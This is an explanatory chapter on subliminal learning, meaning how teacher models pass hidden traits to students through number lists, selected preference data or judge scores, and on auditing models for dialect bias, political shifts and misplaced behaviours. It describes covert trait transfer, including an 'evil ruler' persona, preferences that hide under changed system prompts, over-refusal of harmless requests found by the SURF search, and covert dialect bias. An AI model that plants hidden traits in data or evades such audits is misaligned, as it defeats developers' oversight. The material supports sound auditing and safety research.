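Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an explanation that does cover system prompts. They treat a model as an enormous table. Each row is a system prompt s, each column is a user's prompt p with a possible response r, and each entry is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that response. Earlier work by Noah Golowich and colleagues found that such tables have a fairly simple structure, so that vectors of about 10,000 numbers, one for each row and one for each column, reproduce most of the table:

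log Pr[r | p, s] ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩.

Here φ(s) is the vector for the system prompt and ψ(p, r) is the vector for the example. The angle brackets mean an inner product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Write ∅ for an empty system prompt. The score of an example is the change in its log-probability when the system prompt is added:

score = log Pr[r | p, s] − log Pr[r | p, ∅] ≈ ⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r)⟩.

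When s is the owl prompt, the answer "I really love owls" has a high score. A list of numbers usually has a score close to zero, though rarely exactly zero.

Fine-tuning raises the total log-probability of the training responses with no system prompt present. Lecture notes of the same title by Syla and Li (2026) spell out the next step, which rests on an assumption: training mainly moves φ(∅), the model's default position, and leaves the example vectors where they are. The total is then roughly the inner product of φ(∅) with the sum of the example vectors, and the most direct way to increase it is to move φ(∅) along that sum. How far this carries the model towards the owl-loving position depends on

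⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p₁, r₁) + … + ψ(pₙ, rₙ)⟩ ≈ score₁ + … + scoreₙ.

If the scores add up to a clearly positive number, the model ends up behaving somewhat as if it had the system prompt.

Suppose the scores average 0.05, with a random spread (standard deviation) of 1 from one example to the next. If the spread follows a bell curve, about 52 percent of the examples have a positive score and 48 percent a negative one, so a single example is almost worthless as evidence. But the total push grows in proportion to the number of examples n, and the random part only in proportion to its square root:

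push = 0.05 × n, noise ≈ 1 × √n.

A hundred examples give a push of 5 against noise of about 10, while ten thousand give a push of 500 against noise of about 100, which would almost never arise by chance. The push accumulates as it did in the music answers, because the score is the logarithm of the ratio r in the earlier formula, with the prompted model as one author and the unprompted model as the other. Unlike in the music answers, this happens even if no human reader sees any connection between the example and the author.

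A teacher's own lists push in the right direction because a prompted model tends to write what the prompt makes more likely. Averaged over everything the model might write, the score equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This is positive unless the prompt has no effect on the lists.

The account predicts the direction of a change better than it predicts the size. The same 10,000 lists also change the student in other ways, such as making it more likely to answer in bare numbers, and the sum of the scores does not determine how often it will say "owl".

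### Selecting ordinary preference data

If weak correlations add up, a teacher can influence a student without writing anything, just by choosing which existing examples to keep. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on preference data, where a pair's score is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. These differences point in many directions, while ordinary fine-tuning examples are less varied and most already push towards some other behaviour.

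*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes an experiment in which an open-weight model, OLMo2-7B-Instruct, scored the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training helpful assistants. The researchers kept the highest-scoring tenth, removed pairs directly related to the target behaviour, and fine-tuned several models on the rest with no system prompt. They gave the animal and language students ten general-knowledge prompts, a hundred times each.

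Some student models brought up a particular animal that no training example mentioned. For example, an answer about household budgets warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill. Other students replied in a foreign language after training on English text alone, and a third group took on the persona of an evil ruler and recommended crushing dissent. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on data selected in this way makes the target trait stronger than it is in either the original model or a model trained on a random subset of the same pairs. The comparison with a random subset rules out preference training in general as the cause.

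The students could presumably already write Spanish and talk about elephants, so Syla and Li describe the effect as drawing out tendencies a model already has instead of teaching it something new.

The finding is less alarming for an auditor than it may seem, because nearly any large dataset must contain examples that weakly favour nearly any behaviour and others that weakly oppose it. In the full dataset these roughly cancel, and the lean comes from selecting among them. An auditor who looked only for positive scores would be doing what Tschantz calls proxy fishing. Developers use models to filter and rank data, but a filter aimed at quality will favour the filtering model's other preferences only incidentally, and its effect should be far weaker than that of a score built for one trait.

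### What changes inside the student

The log-linear account does not explain which tokens matter or what the student learns. Zur and colleagues proposed that tokens become entangled, so that making one more probable also makes an unrelated one more probable. In Qwen2.5-7B, prompting the model to love owls slightly raises the probability of the number 087. The teacher therefore writes 087 slightly more often, and as the student learns to do the same, it also becomes more likely to write "owl". The link also seems to work in reverse. When they told the model that it loved the number 23, the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1 to 90 percent.

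Entangled tokens are probably not the whole mechanism. When Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from choosing improbable tokens, which should include most entangled numbers, the success rate for owls was still about 28 percent, down from 60. A reader commenting on *It's Owl in the Numbers* recalled that rearranging the numbers greatly weakened the effect in Cloud and colleagues' tests, although the numbers themselves were the same. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect does not depend on entangled tokens.

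Schrodi and colleagues trace the transfer of a preference to divergence tokens, the points in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different next numbers. A teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats differ at roughly 5 to 18 percent of tokens. The preference still transferred when students were trained on those tokens alone, but little or none of it did when they were trained on all the others. Fine-tuning a single early layer of the student was also enough to transfer the preference, though even rewording the prompts usually suppressed the effect.

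The third proposal concerns what the student learns. A steering vector is a set of numbers that, when added to a model's activations, pushes its behaviour in some direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, computed two of them:

teacher's vector = average activations with the trait prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt,

student's vector = average activations after fine-tuning − average activations before it.

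The student's vector grew steadily more similar in direction to the teacher's during training. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared, even though the system prompt was still in place. When they added the vector to a model without that prompt, the model's numbers transferred the trait. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed only a little over half of the student's new preference, so something else must also be involved.

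This account also helps predict which animal preferences will transfer. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with vectors for 16 animals. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on its stated favourite, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Across all 16 animals, the strength of steering and the strength of transfer had a correlation of 0.75. Students also learned random vectors from their teachers, but showed no visible trait as a result.

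The three proposals are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found signs of all three in one model. It studied a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice tests. The preference passed to students in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, ignoring the divergence tokens during training cut the shift to a quarter of its size, entanglement predicted which letters transferred best, and the bias corresponded to a direction in the activations.

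*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) gives one reason why these experiments usually use tens of thousands of examples. The student has to infer the vector behind noisy outputs, and errors that are barely noticeable in a single step can dominate the result of a long run.

### Why some effects cross model families

Selected preference data can pass on a preference to students from a different family than the selecting model, whereas number lists mostly do not. Aden-Ali and colleagues attribute this transfer to different models having similar example vectors ψ, so a pair that leans towards owls for one model leans the same way for another. That similarity cannot hold equally for all text, or number lists would also pass on preferences between families.

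According to Blank and colleagues, adding a vector to a model's activations has some effects that any model would show, such as more talk of birds, and others specific to that model, such as a slight excess of certain numbers. Filtering the output to leave only numbers removes the shared effects but keeps the model-specific ones. In one test, they added OLMo's own vector for a trait to its activations and measured how well it predicted numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait. The vector made its predictions worse, which fits the claim that the effects on numbers are model-specific. But it did not improve predictions of Qwen's ordinary text either, so the test does not support the claim that other effects are shared.

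Ordinary text written by a teacher provides better evidence. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text transferred a preference for Catholicism, New York City or Stalin between model families. In a similar experiment, which Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher that favours, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions, and filters then remove any answer that refers to the country. Later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and people and language models could often recognise these traces.

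A cue seems to need to be at least slightly readable to transfer between model families, although Feng and colleagues did get weak transfer between different base models with numbers. An auditor can still use this as a starting point. If an unrelated model wrote or chose the data, a careful search for readable traces is worth the effort. If the teacher shares the student's base model, even data that passes such a search remains suspect, and the best evidence may be a record of which model produced the data and under what system prompt.

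### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of these experiments used LoRA, an inexpensive method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

W₀ is one of the model's original weight matrices, B and A are thin matrices, and α sets the size of the change added to W₀. The rank r limits how many independent directions that change can have, whereas full fine-tuning has no such limit.

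Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students on 10,000 lists at a series of LoRA ranks. Subliminal learning was weak at low ranks, peaked in the middle (at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles), faded at high ranks and was absent under full fine-tuning. They concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in any of three models.

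Feng and colleagues trace the first result to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but under their settings low ranks need a much larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the hump disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, transfer was strong at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. At the higher ranks, repeating 10,000 lists forty times did not work as well as adding new lists.

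The effect also occurs under full fine-tuning, so it can't be an artefact of LoRA. The 87 percent is close to a worst case, however, because Feng and colleagues report each set-up at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherently. They suspect that any restriction on how much a model can change favours simple solutions. A slight preference for cats that accounts for thousands of lists is a simpler change to the weights than memorising them all. Consistent with this, penalties on large changes to the weights also strengthened the effect. The same dataset may therefore transfer a strong preference or none at all, depending on the developer's training settings.

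Nief and colleagues' other main finding still holds. They varied the students' system prompt in training and in testing, this time with a teacher that loved wolves. The table gives the percentage of answers at rank 32 that named a wolf.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
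| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named a wolf almost every time under that prompt and almost never under Qwen's. Feng and colleagues tested their students only with the default system prompt used in training, so their results don't show whether changing the prompt matters. An auditor who tests a model under a different system prompt from the one in its training data could miss the preference. An auditor could also miss it by asking about it directly. Some of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the preferred animal in answers to everyday questions.

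### A judge's scores in reinforcement learning

A teacher that only judges what the student writes has even fewer ways to convey its preferences. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) explored a version of this setup with one copy of Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and another as the student. Kim and Choi (2026) write in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that such labels do carry a judge's traits, but that the method first subtracts a neutral judge's scores, which makes the trait stand out. They asked whether a trait could survive in a judge's full scores during ordinary reinforcement learning.

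The student was trained with group relative policy optimization, a common method that reinforces attempts the judge scores above the group's average. It made eight attempts at each prompt, each a list of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, given a preference for one animal by either a system prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to it, and the student never saw any text the judge had written.

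Reinforcement learning changes a student in many ways unrelated to animals, so each run had a twin whose judge preferred a different animal. Kim and Choi measured how far the two students' preferences moved apart. The difference between the judges' scores for a list is close to the log-linear score, with a second animal's prompt in place of the empty one. To a first approximation, the gap between the students grows with

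the sum over attempts of d × k,

where d is how much more one judge favours the attempt than the other does, and k is how much a step towards that attempt also raises the student's preference for the first judge's animal. Here too, many weak terms can add up, but only if d and k tend to have the same sign.

Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of two small students (Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B), two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two combinations because the student wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal by more than chance would explain, with an expected false-discovery rate of 5 percent. For two combinations, they also rewarded both students with the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared, which is good evidence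 that the difference between the judges had caused it.

The carriers were mundane patterns in the judges' choices. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal's prompt gave the judge a slight bias towards larger or smaller numbers. Much of that bias remained when the prompt told the judge to hate the animal, so naming the animal seems to matter more than expressing affection for it, and "preference" may be too strong a word for what these judges passed on. Transfer occurred in five of six combinations with "love" in the prompt, three with "hate" and two with a neutral mention.

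The effects were also small. In the combinations with a clear result, the odds of naming one animal over the other differed between the twin students by about 2 to 18 percent, and the students' actual answers showed no reliable change. Judges from the other model family produced no detectable transfer in any combination, and neither did larger judges from either family in the combinations Kim and Choi tried. These judges scored lists differently depending on their animal, but they favoured different lists, which did not change the student's preference.

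Kim and Choi then tested manners instead of animals, using judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The Qwen student's description of itself moved towards harshness after its judge had scored only made-up words and numbers. Six of twelve combinations showed a clear shift at the end of training, but two of those shifts were in the opposite direction to the judge's preference. Where the student's choice between descriptions of itself followed the judge's preference, it moved by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi call this a safety risk in standard training. That is a fair warning, but the students were tiny, training lasted only 80 steps, and the judge's score was a probability, whereas many judges give a written grade. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference in two combinations, so a coarser grade might also carry a trait, as long as it still put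 the attempts in order.

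## Testing the trained model for unequal treatment and shifted attitudes

An auditor who suspects a dataset next needs to know whether the model trained on it behaves differently. Discrimination researchers have long checked employers and lenders with the disparate impact test, which compares outcomes between groups regardless of how the decisions were made. The test suits language models because the auditor needs only the model's answers.

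### The four-fifths rule and the two-proportion test

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen written applications. An auditor submits 100 applications in Standard American English and 100 in African American English, and the model recommends 60 and 45 of them respectively. The four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, divides the lower rate by the higher one:

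ratio = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

Under the rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of disparate impact, so this model fails.

The rule takes no account of sample size. If the model had recommended 12 of 20 applications in one dialect and 9 of 20 in the other, the ratio would also be 0.75, although three different decisions would have closed the gap. The two-proportion test deals with this by measuring the gap in standard errors, the typical size of a chance difference. Overall, the model recommended 105 of the 200 applications, or p = 0.525, so

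z = (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.15 ÷ 0.071 ≈ 2.1.

If the model treated the two dialects alike, z would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction by chance about 5 percent of the time. The gap is therefore barely significant at the 5 percent level. The same gap with 20 applications in each dialect would give a z of only 0.95.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 applications in each dialect and rates of 60 and 58 percent, the ratio is 0.97, which is close to equal, but z is 2.9. An employer has a limited number of applicants, but an auditor of a language model can generate answers until almost any difference becomes significant. The ratio has a weakness too, since it depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a model refuses 2 percent of one group's requests and 1 percent of another's, the ratio is 0.99 for requests answered but 0.5 for refusals. Reporting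 both rates along with the ratio and z is safer.

A low ratio does not by itself make a practice unlawful. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes US lending law at the time, which let a lender keep a neutral policy with unequal effects if it served a legitimate business need that no less disparate policy would meet. But an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the CFPB's 2026 rule ended disparate impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Workers can still sue, because the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act have expressly covered disparate impact since 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Weerts and colleagues explain that in the European Union, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless whoever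 applies it can show a proportionate justification. Neither body of law covers most unstated preferences. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that most non-discrimination statutes cover only protected characteristics, and a chatbot that shows every user the same political lean does not obviously disadvantage any protected group.

### Matched-guise tests of dialect

The dialect example has a real counterpart. In a matched-guise test, a method from sociolinguistics, listeners hear recordings in different dialects or languages and rate the speakers' character. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this test for language models. The researchers showed a model a text in one of the two dialects, without mentioning race, and looked at which traits the model attributed to the writer. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*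 reports that the models tested, GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, RoBERTa and T5, described speakers of African American English as dirty, stupid or lazy. The models also tended to assign those speakers less prestigious jobs.

When the prompt named the writer's race, the same models were comparatively positive about African Americans. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this contrast was especially pronounced for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training apparently changed what the models said about race but not how they responded to dialect, so an auditor who tested only prompts that mention race would have passed them.

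Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test with 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each pair consists of an original tweet in African American English and a version that a crowdworker had rewritten in Standard American English with the same intent. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. For each trait, the researchers calculated an effect size called Cohen's d,

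d = average difference within pairs ÷ standard deviation of those differences,

which, unlike z, does not grow just because there are more tweets.

The models rated African American English more negatively when they saw one tweet at a time, and the gap widened when they saw both versions of a tweet side by side. Testing a model on one application at a time could therefore make it look fairer than it would be when ranking a shortlist. The researchers also fine-tuned models to give both versions the same score. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets singly, but not consistently when they compared tweets side by side.

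Naming the dialect in the prompt made the gap even larger, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to the earlier findings. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race rather than a dialect, and developers have probably put more effort into training models not to insult a race.

Kondapally and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, all released in 2024. There appear to be no published matched-guise results for a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how current models would do. The nearest evidence is from the *ImplicitBBQ* benchmark, on which three closed models were about equally biased whether the prompt named a group or only implied it. That is mildly encouraging, but multiple-choice questions about implied groups cannot replace ratings of dialect.

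Matching the prompts also changes the arithmetic. Suppose the 200 applications in the earlier example are 100 pairs, each with the same content in both dialects. The pairs in which both versions get the same decision say nothing about the dialects. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model recommends only the Standard American English version, and c the number in which it recommends only the other. Then

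z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c).

With 60 and 45 recommendations, b − c is always 15, but b + c can range from 15 to 95. If b is 15 and c is 0, the model never prefers the African American English version and z is 3.9. If b is 55 and c is 40, rewriting an application changes the decision almost every time, in both directions, and z is 1.5. The same two rates can therefore be strong or weak evidence of bias, and an auditor needs the paired results to tell which.

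A matched-guise test does not show where a bias came from. *Dialect vs Demographics* mentions two possible sources in training. Filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from the text used for initial training, and reward models, which score answers during later training, often give African American English lower scores than other text.

### The direction test and clustered answers

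To look for a shifted attitude, the auditor gives the same prompts to the model before and after training and compares the answers. Graham and colleagues did this with the GPT-4.1 models they had trained on economics, using questions about physical directions, which share only vocabulary with politics. They asked each model 160 questions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, and repeated each question 50 times. The table shows how often the models chose right, clockwise, starboard or east.

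| Choice | Before training | After right-leaning economics | After left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Counterclockwise or clockwise | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Port or starboard | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| West or east | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All questions | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

After training on right-leaning economics, the overall share rose from 0.47 to 0.54. The ratio is 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the two-proportion test, with 8,000 answers from each model, gives

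z = 0.07 ÷ √(0.505 × 0.495 × 2/8,000) ≈ 9,

which chance would almost never produce. The pass means little, since the 0.8 threshold is a convention for hiring, and it also depends on which models the auditor compares. Between the left-trained and right-trained models, the ratio is 0.78, a fail.

The 9 is misleading too, because it assumes 8,000 independent answers. If a model always turns right at the fork, asking it 50 times reveals no more than asking once. Answers to the same question form a cluster, and the usual correction divides the number of answers by

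1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 15.7, so 8,000 answers are worth about 510 independent ones and z falls to 2.2. If every question always got the same answer (ρ = 1), they would be worth only 160, and z would be about 1.3.

This correction is too harsh here, since both models answered the same questions. A question that pulls every model to the right affects both shares, and much of that pull cancels in a comparison. The better method is to calculate the change for each question and treat the 160 changes as the data:

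standard error = s ÷ √160,

where s is the standard deviation of the changes. The average change of 0.07 is more than two standard errors from zero if s is below about 0.44. It could only be larger if many questions swung by 40 points or more in one direction or the other, so the shift is probably real. The published table has no confidence interval to confirm this. For their political questions, Graham and colleagues did allow for clustering. They averaged the five answers to each question, drew new sets of questions at random from the originals 10,000 times, and took the range that contained the middle 95 percent of the resulting averages.

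The training run is another source of chance, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. Asking more questions would not remove this variation. For the direction test, consistent results across several models are better evidence on this point than the 8,000 answers. Graham and colleagues also tested models trained on the conversational version of the economics answers and on the business finance answers. All three right-trained models scored 0.54 or 0.55, and all three left-trained models scored between 0.39 and 0.42.

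The models probably learned something superficial. Their answers to the east and west questions did not shift, which Graham and colleagues take as a sign of a shallow association between words. But the share is 0.50 for all seven models, as it would be if each question had one obvious answer, so those questions may have been unable to detect a shift. The rightward shift is statistically clear but harmless in practice. Port and starboard contributed most of it, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many questions used each pair of words.

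### Baselines, answer formats and controls

Comparing the trained model with the original is necessary but not sufficient, as the balanced economics data has already shown. The problem is worse on some tests than on others. Graham and colleagues gave their models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that scores economic views from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The original GPT-4.1 scored −8.4, the model trained on right-leaning economics scored −4.0, and the model trained on balanced answers scored −3.5. Since balanced training moved the score at least as far to the right, the right-trained model's shift is not clear evidence that the slant had an effect. The direction test has no balanced model, but its left-trained and right-trained models moved in opposite directions, and a general effect of fine-tuning would have moved them the same way.

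The auditor must also decide how to score the answers. Free-text answers are closest to what users see, but they need a judge, usually another language model. Whenever Graham and colleagues' judges disagreed about the direction of a shift, one of them had measured it as within 0.01 of zero. A judge can therefore detect a large shift, but the result for a small one may depend on which judge the auditor picks.

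Forced-choice questions don't need a judge to score the answers. Graham and colleagues wrote 159 questions, each with one left-coded and one right-coded option, and told the model to reply with a letter. Models favour options by position, and the right-coded option was originally always listed first, so the researchers ran the test again in both orders. The table gives the percentage of left-coded choices.

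| Model | Right-coded option first | Left-coded option first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61 | 78 | 70 |
| Right-leaning economics | 23 | 62 | 42 |
| Balanced economics | 61 | 58 | 59 |
| Left-leaning economics | 84 | 87 | 86 |

Training changed the model's position effect as well as its political leanings. After training on right-leaning economics, reversing the order of the answer options changed the model's usual answer on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 18 percent before. The model appeared to move 38 points to the right in the original order, but the shift averaged 27 points over both orders. Comparing the trained model with the original does not remove this error, because their position effects differ. Graham and colleagues do not report both orders for Gemma, so some of the 18-point drop in its left-coded choices may also be a position effect.

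Even after this correction, the forced-choice shift is larger than the one the judges found in free text, where right-leaning economics moved GPT-4.1 by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scales are different, but a slight lean can decide every choice between two options while barely affecting an essay. Forced choice is therefore the more sensitive test, but free text gives a better idea of what users will notice. In the dialect results, a side-by-side comparison also produced the larger gap.

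Negative controls are questions that the attitude should not affect. If the answers to them change as much as the answers to the other questions, the test is measuring something else, such as tone. The political results are easier to trust than the wellness results because answers to the political controls barely changed.

### Searching for behaviour that no one thought to test

An auditor can use these tests to check only for preferences they have already thought of, however many tests they add. Adding tests also produces more false alarms. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 200 tests on an unchanged model would produce about ten. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm across all 200 tests below 5 percent would require a z of about 3.7 on each test, and detecting a weak preference would then take far more questions.

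*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, a tool that automates part of the search. Developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A model may learn to produce that behaviour in response to some incidental feature of the chunk, such as its formatting or phrasing. For example, when asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child accidentally locked in a room as a riddle.

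These failures can depend on small differences in wording. Haiku wrongly answered "no" in all 20 trials of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and in none of the 20 trials of "Is it true that 2+5=7?" An auditor who tested only the second wording would have missed the failure.

SURF starts with a written description of a misplaced behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right. It also needs a long list of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions like "the query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues extracted theirs from the prompts used to fine-tune Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. The search then repeats four steps:

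1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
2. Give the prompts to the model under test.
3. Have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the misplaced behaviour.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far, and make their attributes more likely in the next round.

The weight of an attribute a is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it:

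w(a) = Σ sⱼ over kept prompts j with attribute a.

Suppose the search has kept three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 40. The first two are yes-or-no questions, the first also mentions a law, and the third uses formal vocabulary. Adding up the scores for each attribute gives weights of 170 for yes-or-no questions, 90 for laws and 40 for formal vocabulary. If these were the only attributes, the next round would draw them with probabilities of 57, 30 and 13 percent. An attribute that scores well early is therefore drawn more often later, and separate searches end up favoring different attributes. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel.

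The searches targeted five behaviours: unnecessary code, analysis that ignores the user's distress or other needs, irrelevant mathematics, unwarranted rebuttals, and refusals of harmless requests. For each search, the table shows the percentage of the 75 final outputs that actually showed the behaviour.

| Model | Refusal | Rebuttal | Analysis | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
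| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These figures reflect the failures the search found, not how often the models fail in ordinary use. The 100 for Sonnet means that the search filled its list with harmless requests that Sonnet refused, including a routine coding question that mentioned invoices and vouchers. A low figure could mean either that the model behaves well or that the search failed, as Murray and colleagues note about the maths column.

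A search that keeps the worst answers will also pick up flukes. To check for this, the researchers took the top 45 prompts from each search, rewrote each one in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to every version. Except in maths, the misplaced behaviour generally appeared in tens of percent of the answers, and rewording reduced the rate only slightly, so most of the prompts had exposed a consistent habit. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them, so users of those products would probably see fewer failures than the table suggests.

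SURF only partly helps auditors find preferences they haven't imagined. It finds prompts that nobody would have thought of, but the auditor must still describe the behaviour to look for. The description can be broad, such as "expresses an opinion the user did not ask for", although Murray and colleagues did not try one like that. The search also cannot easily reach features missing from Tülu 3's prompts, and the researchers tested only single replies, not longer conversations.

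For shifted attitudes, a bigger limitation is that the judge scores one answer at a time. A model could shift as far as GPT-4.1 did after training on right-leaning economics without giving any answer that a judge would call a failure. The auditor could instead show the judge the answers from before and after training together, and steer the search toward the prompts where they differ most. Because this search would pick the most extreme cases, the auditor would then need fresh prompts to measure the size of any shift. Murray and colleagues' companion tool, TURF, takes a failure that SURF has found and searches the training data for the feature behind it.

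## Searching the training data for features that track the preference

If the tests show that a model has an unstated preference, the auditor next looks for its source in the training data. Researchers who study lending and hiring use a correlated-feature audit, in which they choose an attribute such as race and measure how well the other features in a dataset predict it, alone or in combination. These measures carry over to text fairly easily, but the auditor has no labelled attribute to predict, because nobody has labelled the examples with a preference that none of them states.

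### Mutual information and the balanced error rate

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 answers from source A and 1,000 from source B. Of A's answers, 600 end with a one-line summary, compared with 200 of B's. Mutual information measures how much the summary reveals about the source:

I = Σ p(x, s) log₂ [p(x, s) ÷ (p(x) p(s))].

Here x is the presence or absence of a summary, s is the source, and the sum runs over the four combinations. The result is 0 if summaries are equally common in both sources, and 1 bit if they always identify the source. In this case,

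I ≈ 0.175 − 0.117 − 0.100 + 0.166 ≈ 0.12 bits,

which indicates some connection but is hard to interpret.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a test with a more concrete meaning. The auditor trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the other columns and calculates its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups. In the example, the best guess is A when there is a summary and B when there is none. That guess is wrong for 400 of A's answers and 200 of B's, so

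balanced error = (0.40 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.30.

Random guessing gives a balanced error of 0.5. Averaging the two error rates matters when the groups differ in size. If only 1 percent of the answers came from A, a classifier that always predicted "B" would be right 99 percent of the time, but its balanced error would still be 0.5.

Feldman and colleagues also proved a link between this test and the four-fifths rule. Let β be the share of the minority group that a decision selects, and π the share of the majority. Anyone who sees only the decisions can use them to guess the group, by assuming that everyone selected belongs to the majority. This guess is wrong for a share β of the minority and a share 1 − π of the majority:

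balanced error = (β + 1 − π) ÷ 2.

A decision fails the rule when β is at most 0.8π, or in other words when π is at least 1.25β. Substituting this gives

balanced error ≤ 1/2 − β/8.

Any decision that fails the rule therefore predicts the group at least this well. For instance, the screening model that recommended 45 percent of one dialect's applications and 60 percent of the other's has a threshold of 0.444, and its decisions predict the dialect with a balanced error of 0.425. The reverse is more useful because it lets an auditor clear the dataset before anyone trains a model on it. If even the best possible classifier has an error above the threshold, no decision based on those columns that selects a share β of the minority can fail the rule.

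A dataset that the auditor cannot clear is not necessarily harmful. The other half of the theorem shows only that some decision based on those columns would fail the rule, such as one that selects whoever looks like a member of the majority. A model trained for another purpose might not make such a decision. The test therefore measures what Weerts and colleagues call proxy capacity rather than proxy use.

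Feldman and colleagues tried the test on records of loan applicants, incomes and a firefighters' promotion exam, including versions they had altered to hide the protected attribute. When the balanced error was above the threshold, the three kinds of classifier they trained almost never failed the four-fifths rule, and the few that did failed it by very little.

The test has two weaknesses that matter for language models. First, a poor classifier may miss a pattern that a large model would find, so the auditor needs a predictor about as capable as the audited model. Second, the threshold approaches 0.5 as β shrinks. If a model shows some behaviour in 1 percent of its answers to one group, the threshold is 0.499, which is practically the same as the 0.5 expected from guessing.

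The test does not require tabular data. Ceccon and colleagues ran their version on chest X-rays as well as tables, and their classifier predicted the patient's gender from the image with an AUC of 0.998. The same approach would work on text if someone could supply the labels.

### Proxy capacity and rare features

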